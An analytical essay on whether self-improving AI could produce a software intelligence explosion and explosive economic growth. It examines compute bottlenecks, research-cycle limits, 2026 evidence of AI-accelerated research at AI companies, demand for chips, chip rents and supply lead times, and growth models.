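Tadepalli counts only the compute that runs AI researchers, but researchers also need compute to test their ideas. If a company had 100 times as many researchers but could run no more experiments, many of them would have little to do. They might make up for the shortage of compute by designing better experiments. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily research labour can replace compute. If σ is above one, labour can replace compute well enough for progress to continue, but if σ is below one, extra labour eventually becomes almost useless without extra compute.

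The table shows the total research effort from multiplying labour while compute stays the same. It uses the standard formula for a constant σ, with the arbitrary choice of equal starting weights for the two inputs.

| σ | Research effort with 100 times the labour | With 10,000 times the labour |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2.58 | 35 | 3,200 |
| 1 | 10 | 100 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 2 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 |

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated σ from the choices of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek. Their data consist of 27 yearly observations from 2014 to 2024. Compute became much cheaper relative to wages over that period. If the companies responded by using far more compute per employee, compute and labor are probably good substitutes. The resulting estimate of σ is 2.58.

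In a second version, Whitfill and Wu replace the amount of research compute with the number of experiments it allows at nearly the size of the company's largest models. Those models kept growing, so each such experiment became more expensive even as chips got cheaper. The estimate of σ then drops to −0.10. A negative value is impossible in their model, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero. At zero, extra researchers achieve nothing unless the number of experiments grows too.

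The two results imply opposite answers. A software explosion is possible with σ at 2.58 if the return to research is high enough. If σ is near zero, an explosion would require ideas to become so much easier to find that a constant human workforce could also produce one, which Whitfill and Wu find fairly implausible.

The data aren't good enough to show which estimate is right. For lack of better figures, Whitfill and Wu assume that every company's research compute was always a third of its training compute, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. Cunningham and colleagues report that Epoch AI has since estimated that experiments took about 90 percent of OpenAI's research and development compute that year. Using the wrong ratio would not affect the estimates if the true ratio had stayed constant, but if it changed over time, the assumption could distort both. The second estimate is especially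 sensitive to this, because a constant ratio means that the number of large experiments a company could run never changed.

Eth and Davidson answer the bottleneck argument by saying that algorithmic progress also reduces the compute each experiment needs. If training a model of a given capability takes half as much compute, the same chips can run twice as many experiments that train such a model. This reply works when researchers can learn what they need from models of a given capability, but not if they have to test ideas at the full size of the latest model, because the company will use the more efficient algorithms to build a better model with all of its training compute.

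AI could still get around that problem by learning more from small tests. If researchers could predict full-scale results from experiments at a thousandth of the scale, the same chips would allow 1,000 times as many useful experiments. Whitfill and Wu hold this skill constant in their model, but AI systems that were much better than people at such predictions could ease the bottleneck without new chips.

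However, small tests may miss many of the best ideas, because an improvement that helps only large models is easy to overlook in a small one. Gundlach and colleagues (2025), whose findings Cunningham and colleagues summarise, studied pretraining, the first and broadest stage of training a language model. They found that algorithmic efficiency grew 1.5-fold a year at small scale and 2.5-fold a year at the scale of frontier models. Over seven years, those rates compound to gains of 17-fold and 610-fold.

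This finding also undermines the figure of 6.5 in the three-factor condition. That figure comes from the effect of compute on capability, so it applies to algorithms only if their benefits don't depend on scale. If only the 1.5-fold yearly gain remained once compute stopped growing, the loop's strength would be 0.21, as in the first row of the calibration table.

Cunningham and colleagues suggest that researchers may have found algorithms that work best at large scale because their employers were paying for ever larger training runs. With a fixed stock of chips, researchers would have reason to look instead for algorithms that make better use of it, as academic labs with small budgets already do. This is plausible, but it can't be confirmed from the historical record because the frontier labs' compute has grown quickly throughout.

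### The length of a research cycle

Even with enough chips, each round of AI self-improvement takes time, which Ord (2026) calls the generation time in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*. An AI has to find an improvement, and the company has to train and test the next model, before the improvement helps with the next round of research. Equations that treat progress as continuous leave out this delay, and in them capability can reach infinity in finite time. That can't happen if the generation time has a minimum, however much each generation improves on the last.

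Suppose each generation of AI doubles algorithmic efficiency. The first generation takes twelve months, and each later one takes half as long as the one before. Infinitely many generations would then fit into 24 months. If each generation must take at least one month, only five finish in that time, making algorithms 32 times as efficient. By month 36, they are about 130,000 times as efficient. The minimum generation time prevents infinite growth in a finite time, but still allows efficiency to double every month.

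Ord expects growth in an explosion to speed up at first, as AI replaces slower human work and shortens the cycle. Once the cycle can get no shorter, growth might continue at a constant fast rate until it slows near a ceiling set by the hardware, the data or the basic design of the models. Eth and Davidson also treat training time as an obstacle, but suggest that AI could shorten training runs as it makes them more efficient.

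Burtsev (2026) arrives at a similar speed limit in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*. He uses a "reproduction number" to compare how much a gain in capability boosts later research with how fast research gets harder. Gains amplify themselves when this number exceeds one. If it is 1.5 and an improvement takes six months to feed back into research, a company's small initial advantage can grow by at most 50 percent every six months, however much research the company does.

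### Signs of acceleration in 2026

Ramez Naam, a technology writer, estimates in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026) that the loop would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. He argues that real research is harder than the tests on which AI does well, that impressive results come with sharply diminishing returns, and that companies need exponentially more resources just to keep up the pace. Better AI may therefore be needed to prevent a slowdown. He still expects AI to improve faster than almost any other technology, and says that better data could change his mind.

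Naam's shortfall is much larger than the factor of 1.8 in the calibration by Cunningham and colleagues. With their values for the other two factors, his shortfall would mean that AI had raised total research effort by only about 30 to 60 percent over those 16 ECI points. That could be right, given how unreliable the reported fourfold gain is. The NanoGPT experiment also supports his point about diminishing returns.

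His claim that there is no sign of runaway acceleration is harder to assess. Epoch AI finds strong evidence that progress has sped up on three of four measures of AI capability since 2023. The speed-up seems to come from reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering. They brought a one-off jump in performance and have improved two to three times as fast as other models. But a new kind of model can speed up progress even if AI did little of the research behind it, so the speed-up doesn't show that the software loop is strong.

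Evidence from inside the AI companies bears more directly on the loop. According to Cunningham and colleagues, Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* compares Claude's research decisions with human researchers' decisions. In April 2026, the Claude Mythos Preview model made the better choice 64 percent of the time, up from 50 percent for 2025 models. The code each engineer added per day rose about eightfold between 2024 and the second quarter of 2026, but lines of code are a poor measure of research because AI can easily write more code than a problem needs.

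AI researchers' use of AI grew quickly over the summer. Patel (2026), in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, cites an Anthropic figure that Claude was leading more than 26 percent of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from under 1 percent in February. At OpenAI, the top tenth of researchers by AI use used about $1,000 worth of coding agents a day at the start of the summer and more than $7,000 worth by the end of August. These figures show how heavily researchers now rely on AI, but their discoveries may not have grown as fast as their spending.

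Patel also disputes the idea that AI's strength on well-defined problems matters little for real research. Mathematicians want new concepts as well as proofs, and AI has been better at proofs. But AI companies mostly want changes that make training cheaper or models better, which they can test for directly. On this view, an AI without much originality could still speed up AI research a great deal by trying a huge number of ideas. Those tests use compute, however, so compute may still limit progress.

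The best attempt so far to measure the overall effect is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR's staff spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about fifteen of its employees. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that progress on Anthropic's own version of the ECI since October 2025 has been 1.9 times as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. It also reports METR's guess that AI accounts for about 80 percent of the current acceleration, though other causes probably played a part in late 2025.

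*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR is also confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the change. If so, the pace of algorithmic progress must have more than doubled. Suppose that compute and algorithms each accounted for half of the earlier progress, and that compute's contribution stayed the same. For total progress to run at 1.9 times its old pace, the contribution of algorithms had to rise 2.8-fold ((1.9 − 0.5) / 0.5).

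The estimate is less certain than it looks. Other reasonable ways of analysing the tests give values from 1.1 to 2.9, and the estimate falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from other companies. Much of the evidence concerns tasks with clear answers. To keep it from competitors, Anthropic also removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't fully check the reasoning.

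Anthropic put the speed-up at less than a factor of two in its public August risk report, but called a higher figure plausible in a private version, according to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026). METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the leading indicators in the private version. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR considers it plausible that Anthropic's July models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research.

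METR's findings are strong evidence against the view that AI has barely affected AI research, but they don't refute Naam's conclusion about a self-sustaining loop. Anthropic's compute was growing quickly throughout, including the compute available to run AI researchers and experiments, so its experience doesn't show what would happen with a fixed stock. Burtsev shows that a company with more compute can progress faster without its loop getting any closer to sustaining itself. A loop can also become self-sustaining before anyone sees unusual acceleration.

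Studying one company at a time could also understate the loop's strength. In an example using Burtsev's formula, two labs each have a reproduction number of 0.6 from their own discoveries, and each gains another 0.5 from the other's. Neither lab could sustain acceleration alone, but together they reach 1.1. Published research, staff who change jobs and AI tools that other companies can buy all spread improvements between labs. Secrecy about research methods would weaken the effect.

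Lorica reports that METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration at Anthropic over the next year. Another year of rapid growth in compute would make that acceleration easier, but would leave open the harder question of whether research can accelerate with a fixed stock of compute.

### Effective compute on the same chips

How far a software-only acceleration would widen the gap between effective and physical compute depends heavily on the strength of the loop.

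The next table shows effective compute as a multiple of its starting value if the numbers of chips and human researchers stay fixed from a moment when efficiency is tripling each year. The calculation assumes that 1 percent more research effort makes research 1 percent faster, and that the strength of the loop stays constant.

| Strength of the loop | After 1 year | 2 years | 3 years | 4 years |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
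| 0.56 (today's calibration) | 2.5 | 4.7 | 7.7 | 12 |
| 1 | 3 | 9 | 27 | 81 |
| 1.2 | 3.5 | 18 | 217 | 38,000 |

At today's estimated strength, progress slows once staff and chips stop growing, and efficiency rises by only about 50 percent in the fourth year. At a strength of 1.2, the first year is close to the present trend, but efficiency rises 12-fold in the third. The last figure in the table is probably unattainable, because efficiency would be doubling every month by the end of the fourth year. If each research cycle took three months and doubled efficiency, efficiency could rise at most 16-fold in a year.

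Reaching the 217-fold gain with chips alone would take about 5.6 years at the recent growth rate of 2.6-fold a year. By then, AI spending would have risen to roughly a quarter of world output, unless output or price-performance grew much faster. Software improvements could provide the same effective compute in three years with no increase in capital spending.

Such a gain may not make AI better at everything. Ord points out that even unlimited effective compute might not make current kinds of models good at tasks where quality can't be measured automatically.

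## Would self-improving AI speed up the building of chips and data centres?

Better software can make existing chips more productive within weeks, while a new chip factory takes four to five years to build. Self-improving AI would probably raise the demand for compute and eventually help produce more of it. In the first year or two, though, much of the extra spending would raise the price of compute that already existed or was on order.

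### Does more efficient AI need more chips?

When algorithms improve, each task takes less compute, but more tasks become worth doing. The balance depends on e, the price elasticity of demand: a 1 percent fall in the price of a task raises the number of tasks by e percent. Let A be efficiency, measured as the number of tasks that one unit of compute completes, and let c be the price of that unit. A task then costs c/A. If AI companies pass their savings on, customers buy k × (c/A)^(−e) tasks, where k stands for everything else that affects demand. Each task uses 1/A units of compute, so

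compute demanded = k × (c/A)^(−e) × (1/A) = k × c^(−e) × A^(e−1)

If k and c stay the same, doubling efficiency multiplies the demand for compute by 2^(e−1). Demand rises by 41 percent if e is 1.5 and falls by 19 percent if e is 0.7. The table also covers a tenfold gain in efficiency and the 217-fold gain that a software loop of strength 1.2 would produce in three years.

| Price elasticity e | Compute demanded if efficiency doubles | If it rises tenfold | If it rises 217-fold |
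| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1.5 | 1.41 | 3.2 | 15 |
| 1.1 | 1.07 | 1.3 | 1.7 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.7 | 0.81 | 0.50 | 0.20 |

In the bottom row, a software explosion would leave four-fifths of the chips idle unless AI also became able to do new things. The top rows show the Jevons paradox, in which using a resource more efficiently raises total consumption of it. The economist William Stanley Jevons described this effect for coal in the nineteenth century.

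AI has already produced a small efficiency gain of this kind. OpenAI's *Advancing the price-performance frontier with GPT-5.6* reports that the model's work on kernels, the core code that runs a model's calculations on a chip, helped cut the cost of serving it by 20 percent. OpenAI, quoted in Willison (2026), says that GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest version, looked for calculations it could do in advance, skip or run in parallel. A 20 percent lower cost means 25 percent more work per dollar. By the formula, such a gain raises the demand for compute by 12 percent if e is 1.5 and lowers it by 6 percent if e is 0.7.

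The available estimates put e close to one. *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) finds short-run elasticities just above one and concludes that there is limited scope for a Jevons paradox. It compares companies that sell the same open model at different prices, so the result includes customers who switched to a cheaper seller. The short-run elasticity for AI use as a whole is probably lower. Over several years, the elasticity could be higher, because companies need time to find new uses for cheap AI.

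A natural experiment in the summer of 2026 has a similar weakness. OpenRouter is a marketplace for many companies' models. Its *GPT 5.6 Discounts & Jevons Paradox* describes what happened when its customers got discounts of 60 percent on Terra and 90 percent on Luna, two smaller versions of GPT-5.6. Daily use, counted in tokens (the pieces of text that models read and write), rose 5.6-fold for Terra and 13.8-fold for Luna.

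Taken at face value, those figures imply elasticities of about 1.9 and 1.1. But roughly three-quarters of the two models' gain in market share came from OpenAI's competitors. Both models were also less than three weeks old when the discounts began, so their use might have grown anyway. This second problem seems minor, since use of Sol, which came out on the same day and kept its price, rose by only 11 percent.

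Business spending suggests that e may be below one for some customers. Phillips (2026), in *AI prices are soaring and crashing at the same time*, reports that token prices have plunged and usage has surged, while spending on AI has slowed sharply. Ara Kharazian, an economist at the payments company Ramp, says the heaviest business users are slowing their spending the most. In the formula, efficiency changes spending by the same factor as compute, A^(e−1), so this slowdown is evidence against a strong Jevons effect. However, token prices are a poor measure of efficiency. Phillips attributes part of the fall to a price war between OpenAI and Anthropic, and OpenAI cut Luna's list price by 80 percent, while the kernel work saved 20 percent.

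Even an elasticity of 1.1 can explain very little of the recent growth in demand for compute. At that elasticity, demand rises by 12 percent if efficiency triples in a year. The world's stock of compute grew by 160 percent in the latest year, and rents still rose. Most of the increase in demand must have come from k, which rises when models learn to do work they couldn't do before, when more people use them, and when AI companies want more chips for research.

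Self-improvement would raise demand for compute mainly by giving AI new abilities. It could also make compute more valuable for research. If a shortage of experiments held back AI's improvement of its own software, AI companies would pay more for chips to run more experiments.

### Chip rents in 2026

Chip rents are the most direct sign of whether demand is outrunning supply. They normally fall as newer chips make old ones less attractive, and in 2025 many observers expected the H100, a chip from 2022, to lose value quickly. Its rent rose instead. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026) tracks one-year rental contracts through a monthly survey of more than 100 buyers and sellers. Ornn, a platform for trading computing power, publishes another index. The Korean article *AI칩 품귀에 엔비디아 구형 H100도 귀해져⋯임대료 22%↑* (정, 2026) gives Ornn's figures for September, and the Ukrainian article *Бульбашка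 ШІ тримається упевнено* (Сизов, 2026) gives SemiAnalysis' and Ornn's figures for the B200, a newer Nvidia chip.

| Chip and index | Earlier hourly rent | Later hourly rent | Change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| H100, one-year contract (SemiAnalysis) | $1.70 in October 2025 | $2.35 in March 2026 | +38% |
| H100 (Ornn) | $2.69 in August 2026 | $3.28 in September 2026 | +22% |
| B200 (Ornn) | $6.38 in September 2026 | $8.92 in December 2026 | +40% |
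| B200 (SemiAnalysis) | $5.52 in September 2026 | $6.62 in December 2026 | +20% |

In the spring, SemiAnalysis asked providers for as few as 64 H100s or H200s, and half had none left. Some customers renewed H100 contracts at the rate they had agreed to two or three years earlier, and a few committed to the same chips until 2028. 정 reports that companies unable to get enough of Nvidia's newer chips were turning to the H100, though its rental price moved between about $2.50 and more than $3 within a month.

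Reports from late 2026 conflict on whether demand for AI servers is weakening. The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* describes a sudden excess of supply in the weeks before it was published. Its *Some AI Developers Are Renting Out Servers They Don’t Need* cites brokers who say that some AI startups are quietly trying to rent out surplus servers. But Сизов quotes two index providers, Ornn and Silicon Data, as seeing no lasting fall in demand. Ornn recorded one brief dip, after the United States restricted the use of advanced chips for Chinese customers.

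Both sides have a commercial interest in this market. Silicon Data has a sister business that brokers computing power, and SemiAnalysis arranges some rentals. Much of the market consists of private deals, so brokers may notice a surplus before it shows up in an index. Rents through early December still point to a shortage. A fall in rents that lasted well into 2027 would be strong evidence that customer demand, rather than factory output, had become the limit.

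### From chip design to a working data centre

A company such as Nvidia designs a chip and sends the design to a fabrication plant, or fab, which makes the processors on silicon wafers. Packaging then joins each processor to stacks of fast memory. Server makers assemble the finished chips into racks, which need power and cooling from a data centre. A shortage at any of these stages can leave the output of the others idle.

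In 2025 Epoch AI estimated how long an AI company would have to wait for different amounts of compute. The investment figures show roughly how much compute a single lab must want before that wait becomes its main constraint.

| Stage | Lab's investment in compute | Lead time |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Renting chips that are already running | Under $30 million | Almost none |
| Buying chips | $30 million to $1 billion | About 6 months |
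| Building a data centre | $3 billion | 1–2 years |
| Building a very large data centre or power plant | $10 billion to $30 billion | 2–3 years |
| Upgrading an existing fab | $30 billion | 2 years |
| Building a new advanced fab | $300 billion | 4–5 years |

These figures are typical, but individual projects vary widely. xAI built its first Colossus data centre in 122 days, while Meta's much larger Hyperion site will take four to five years. Large American power plants have historically taken two to six years to build. Epoch AI chose the low end of that range because AI companies have the money and the motive to remove obstacles.

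In the 2026 shortage, even renting could involve a wait. By spring, customers had booked all the capacity due to open before August or September, according to SemiAnalysis. Anyone ordering a new installation of Blackwell chips, the generation that includes the B200, had to wait until June or July. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, said in July that the company would spend $220 billion in 2026 and still be unable to meet demand (Tunguz, 2026, *There's not enough AI*).

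Memory was among the scarcest inputs. SemiAnalysis estimated that contract prices for two common types of memory chip would be four and five times as high in the first quarter of 2026 as a year earlier. Server makers then raised their prices by more than their own costs had risen. Some data centre operators decided that servers would no longer earn enough at the prices the surge in demand had produced, so they delayed or abandoned installations. This tightened the rental market further.

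SemiAnalysis also found shortages of 3-nanometre wafers at TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most advanced AI chips, and of the high-bandwidth memory packaged with AI processors. Prices jumped for fibre-optic cable, space in existing data centres and gas turbines, which many developers buy to generate power. With so many inputs scarce at once, relieving one shortage would soon expose another. For example, extra wafers are of little use without the memory to go with them.

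### Do larger projects slow the growth of compute?

Epoch AI used these lead times to argue in 2025 that the growth of compute would soon slow. Investors don't know how much a far larger stock of compute would earn, and a thousandfold expansion would be ruinous if they guessed wrong. They are more likely to expand tenfold, see what the products earn, and then decide on the next step. But each tenfold expansion makes a slower stage of construction the main constraint, and adds about a year to the wait before investors see those earnings.

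OpenAI then had more than $15 billion worth of compute, growing 2.2-fold a year. On that trend, it would own $1 trillion worth around 2030. Epoch AI adjusted for lead times and moved the date to about 2035, which implies average growth of only 1.5-fold a year. The slowdown would affect a lab's total compute before it affected its largest training runs, since the lab could move chips from other uses to training for another year or two.

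Compute growth has not slowed so far. Epoch AI reported in May 2026 that the power capacity of OpenAI's data centres had risen from 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023 to 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, testified that the company would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, three times as much as in 2025. Some lead times have also shortened. CoreWeave, a specialist cloud company, took about three months to put newly delivered hardware to work in early 2025, but only weeks by the end of the year.

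Investors have also been able to judge demand before projects are finished. When Anthropic's revenue run rate tripled in a single quarter, lenders and cloud companies could see it long before most of the data centres Anthropic had ordered were running. Anthropic could also get compute sooner by renting data centres that others had built. It agreed to rent all of xAI's Colossus 1, with about 300,000 H100e, and part of Colossus 2 for up to $15 billion a year. Deals like this quickly give one lab more compute but don't increase the world's total.

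The argument may still prove right. OpenAI expects to have a "low double-digit" number of gigawatts in 2027. If that means 12 gigawatts at the end of the year, its capacity will have grown 2.5-fold a year since 2025, down from threefold. The longest lead times also matter most for chips that the industry will want around 2030, because a fab planned today will open around then. Epoch AI acknowledged from the start that the effect could be half as large as it estimated. The past year's figures suggest that the lower estimate is closer, or that the slowdown will come later than Epoch AI expected.

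### Local opposition and legal limits

Public opposition could lengthen the construction stage. Resistance to AI building projects played a part in the November 2026 elections, and Phillips expects the resulting regulation to make AI more expensive to provide. In 2025, Epoch AI had expected permits to be a smaller obstacle than in the past because of the political climate. US federal environmental reviews took an average of about four and a half years between 2010 and 2018, so a return to that pace could double the lead time of a four-year project.

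If a town refuses a data centre, the developer can build elsewhere, so the refusal does not necessarily reduce the world's compute. But few sites have enough power, and a new search takes time while the chips lose value. Opposition would also make existing data centres more valuable, because their owners can replace old chips with newer ones that do more work on the same power, usually without needing the neighbours' consent. Faster AI research would do little to shorten public hearings or court cases, and a rush of new projects could well provoke more of them.

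The chip restrictions that the United States introduced in November 2026 limit who may use chips rather than how many the industry may make. According to Сизов, analysts at an investment bank expect the restrictions to cut Nvidia's sales by as much as $66 billion in 2027. Some cloud providers dropped their Chinese customers. Finn Puklowski, who runs one such company, estimated that this could return about one gigawatt of computing power to the market.

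One gigawatt can power about 900,000 H100e at the ratio of computing power to electricity in OpenAI's data centres at the end of 2025. That is roughly 2 percent of the compute that chipmakers will have sold by the end of 2026, which is enough to explain a brief dip in rents. A legal cap on compute growth would be a much firmer limit, since companies couldn't get around it by paying more or building faster.

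### Higher prices before more chips

Suppose new AI abilities suddenly double the amount of compute that customers want at the current price, so k doubles, and e is 1.1. The extra compute they get depends on the elasticity of supply, s, which is the percentage by which the quantity of compute supplied rises when its price rises by 1 percent. The price rises by a factor of 2^(1/(s+e)). The values of s in the table are illustrative. Zero describes the first months, when the number of chips is nearly fixed, and the larger values describe later years, when new fabs and data centres have had time to open.

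| Elasticity of supply | Price of compute | Quantity of compute | Spending on compute |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | +88% | 0% | +88% |
| 0.5 | +54% | +24% | +92% |
| 3 | +18% | +66% | +97% |

Spending nearly doubles in every case, but at first the extra money buys no additional compute because all of it goes to the owners of chips and the companies that supply them.

If sellers of new chips raise their prices by the same 88 percent, price-performance falls by almost half. At the usual improvement of 30 percent a year, recovering that loss would take about two and a half years. In the growth identity, the lower price-performance could cancel out a higher compute investment share, leaving purchases of compute flat. Anyone who inferred compute growth from capex during such a period would badly overestimate it.

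Large AI labs often rent chips for four or five years at a fixed price, so a rise in rental prices would first hit smaller companies with shorter contracts. Those companies might give up their chips to labs that could pay more, and owners would keep old chips running for longer. Both responses would help leading AI labs before any new fab opened. Buyers could also make the shortage worse. SemiAnalysis describes cloud companies rushing to secure hardware before its price rose further, which pushed the price up.

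SemiAnalysis argues that rents could rise a long way before customers cut back, because AI tools can be worth five to ten times what they cost. If so, customers are less sensitive to price than the table assumes. With an elasticity (e) of 0.7 and fixed supply, the price would rise 2.7-fold before demand fell back to the available quantity. But with elasticity that low, further efficiency gains would reduce demand for compute. The claim that customers will pay almost any price for AI is therefore hard to reconcile with the claim that cheaper AI will greatly increase the number of chips they need, unless AI keeps gaining new abilities.

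The sequence would be different if investors expected the acceleration. They would order chips and start building data centres years in advance, and some of today's capital spending is a bet on such an acceleration. Chips could then be plentiful, and rents on them modest, when it began. The acceleration would still have to be large enough to justify the spending, and investors who built too early would have surplus capacity to dispose of in the meantime.

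### Which steps could AI shorten?

The research organisation Forethought distinguishes the software loop from the hardware loop, which consists of two feedbacks. In the chip technology feedback, AI improves chip designs and manufacturing methods, so each new chip does more. In the chip production feedback, AI and robots produce more chips and build the fabs, power plants and machines needed to make them. The production feedback has much longer delays than the technology feedback.

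AI could probably speed up chip design first. Engineers do most of this work in software, where simulations show fairly quickly whether a change works. The kernel work on GPT-5.6 required a related skill, since the model had to understand in detail how a chip moves and processes data. A better design could also ease the shortage of wafers by getting more computing power from each one. It would help less with a shortage of memory, unless the new chip needed less memory.

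A better algorithm can run on nearly all existing chips, but a better chip design improves only the chips made after it. Suppose that AI doubles the computing power of every new chip at no extra cost. If chip sales keep growing 2.5-fold a year, the latest year's chips make up 60 percent of the stock, so one year after the new design goes on sale, total compute is 60 percent higher than it would otherwise have been. If sales are flat and chips last six years, the gain after one year is only 17 percent. Rapid production therefore speeds up the chip technology feedback, and a long chip shortage would slow it.

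AI could save some time in upgrading existing chip plants, before anyone builds a new one. An upgrade has a two-year lead time. Epoch AI estimates that the equipment takes 12 to 18 months to arrive, and the rest of the time goes into installing it and raising the share of chips that work. AI could help engineers find the causes of defects sooner, but even if this halved the time after delivery, the upgrade would finish only three to six months earlier. Saving more time would require producing the equipment faster, which depends on specialised suppliers with their own lead times.

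New fabs and data centres would be harder to speed up. A new fab takes four to five years, about three of which are construction. An AI that instantly completed all the planning and permit applications would save one or two years at most. The 217-fold gain in the software example also takes three years, so a software explosion could be well advanced before the first fab built in response to it opened.

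Epoch AI suggests that robots might speed up construction and that AI could improve project design, but calls both possibilities very speculative. The Colossus project, finished in 122 days, shows that ordinary workers can already build much faster than usual when money isn't a constraint and power is available. It is much less clear that the whole industry could do the same, because a hundred such projects would compete for the same electricians, turbines and transformers. Epoch AI's estimates also leave out the time needed to train enough workers.

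An industry built and run by robots would remove the shortage of workers, but it would probably come last. It needs robots that can handle varied physical work and factories that can make them in very large numbers. Those factories would face the same delays in getting materials, machines and power as any others. How fast the industry could grow after that depends on how long it takes to build a copy of itself, and on whether AI can speed up hardware research enough to make up for its growing difficulty.

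If robot-run industry could double its capacity every year while chips kept improving by 30 percent a year, its purchases of new compute could grow 2.6-fold a year. That is no faster than the stock of compute grew in the past year. But today's growth depends on AI taking workers, power and factory space from other uses, and it can take only so much. An industry that reproduced itself could keep up that pace without taking a larger share of the economy, until it ran short of land, energy or raw materials.

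## When would faster AI research produce explosive economic growth?

Faster AI research would make economic growth explosive if the extra output paid for enough new AI to raise output by even more in the next round. In standard growth models, this takes surprisingly little automation if AI also does some work outside software research and the tasks left to people don't hold everything else back. But the fastest results assume that the world invests about 25 times its current share of output in compute.

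### One model with all three loops

*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) combines the software, hardware and economic loops in one model. The model has one sector that produces ordinary goods and services and three that do research. Software research improves algorithms, hardware research improves chips, and general research improves the technology that everyone else uses. In each sector, AI does a share of the tasks that people used to do.

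The size of the AI workforce depends on how much the economy has invested in chips, how much computing power a dollar of chips provides and how efficiently the software uses it. These three multiply, so their log growth rates add up:

growth of the AI workforce = growth of investment in chips + growth of price-performance + growth of algorithmic efficiency

Suppose the AI workforce grows by 1 percent while the number of people stays the same. If AI does 5 percent of the tasks in hardware research, total research effort there rises by 0.05 percent. With a return to research of 5, chips eventually become 0.25 percent better, which enlarges the AI workforce again. In ordinary production, AI raises output by 0.05 percent once buildings and machines have expanded in proportion, and investment in chips rises with output. If all these effects together enlarge the AI workforce by more than the original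 1 percent, growth keeps accelerating. The condition is

fY + fS × rS + fH × rH + fA × rA / (1 − a) > 1

| Symbol | Meaning | Estimate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| fY, fS, fH, fA | Shares of tasks that AI does in production, software research, hardware research and general research | Depend on the scenario |
| rS | Return to software research | About 1 |
| rH | Return to hardware research | 5 |
| rA | Return to general research | 0.32 |
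| a | Capital's share of income | 0.4 (workers receive 0.6) |

The last term includes a division because better general technology also leads to more capital. A 1 percent improvement in technology initially raises output by 1 percent. The extra output funds more buildings and machines, which raise output further, and this repeats. If a is 0.4, the total increase in output is 1 / 0.6, or about 1.7 percent.

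In this model, more compute raises economic output, which in turn leads to more compute. The software and hardware terms alone would describe AI research speeding itself up without the wider economy playing a part. The production and general research terms add the effect of a larger economy, which can spend more on chips.

### How much automation is enough?

Davidson, Halperin and colleagues write in *Supercharging AI into explosive growth* that the threshold would be only 13 percent if AI did the same share of tasks in every sector. The estimates in the table give the same figure, because the four terms add up to 7.5 when every share is one, and 1 / 7.5 is about 13 percent.

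Automation would raise growth substantially even below the threshold. Davidson and colleagues find that automating 8 percent of tasks would double the economy's long-run growth rate. Each round of feedback sets off a smaller one, and their effects add up. When the sum in the condition is 0.6, a one-off gain in the AI workforce eventually becomes 2.5 times as large (1 / 0.4). At 0.9, it becomes ten times as large, so the last few percent of automation have a far larger effect than the first few.

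Some sectors contribute much more than others. The next table shows how much each sector would add if AI did all of its work, and how much of that work AI would have to do if every other sector relied on people alone.

| Sector | Contribution if AI does everything | Share needed with no other automation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Production of goods and services | 1.0 | 100% |
| Software research | 1.0 | 100% |
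| Hardware research | 5.0 | 20% |
| General research | 0.53 | Not possible |

Fully automating software research therefore only just reaches the threshold, as does fully automating production. Automating general research alone falls well short. The economists Trammell and Korinek reach a similar conclusion in a review of the wider literature. They find that automating all production would dramatically raise growth, while automating research would speed up the change but might not cause it alone.

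Davidson and colleagues focus mainly on a case in which AI does all software research and 5 percent of the work everywhere else. Software contributes 1.00, hardware 0.25, production 0.05 and general research 0.03, for a total of 1.33. The software loop supplies three-quarters of the total, but the total exceeds one only because of the other contributions.

The result is fairly sensitive to the return to software research, and estimates of that return vary widely. The table includes the estimate from computer chess (0.83) and the one implied by the slowest published rate of algorithmic progress (0.37).

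| Version of the case | Sum |
| --- | --- |
| Central estimates | 1.33 |
| Return to hardware research of 2.5 instead of 5 | 1.20 |
| Return to software research of 0.83 instead of 1 | 1.16 |
| No automation outside software research | 1.00 |
| Return to software research of 0.37 instead of 1 | 0.70 |

Even with the lowest return, raising the automated share elsewhere from 5 to 10 percent would bring the sum back above one. Most of that increase would come from hardware research, so the low thresholds depend heavily on its return of 5. That return means chips have historically improved about five times as fast as research effort has grown. If hardware research contributed nothing, the equal-automation threshold would rise from 13 to about 40 percent.

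The estimate is much more believable as a description of the past than as a forecast, because chips may become harder to improve as designers approach physical limits. The hardware term is also the slowest to take effect, and the condition does not account for that delay. An economy could satisfy the condition and still grow at an unremarkable rate for a long time. Davidson and colleagues warn that near the threshold, output may take many decades to diverge to infinity.

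### A singularity in six years

In the case that adds up to 1.33, a simple simulation by Davidson and colleagues reaches a singularity within six years. The singularity is the date when output becomes infinite in the equations. Real output can't become infinite, so something missing from the model must slow growth by that date.

The simulated economy differs greatly from today's because it starts with compute investment at 25 percent of output, an assumption that Davidson and colleagues call unrealistic. At its recent growth rate, AI capital expenditure would take nearly seven years to reach that share, longer than the whole simulated path to the singularity. Davidson and colleagues also report slower results in an appendix.

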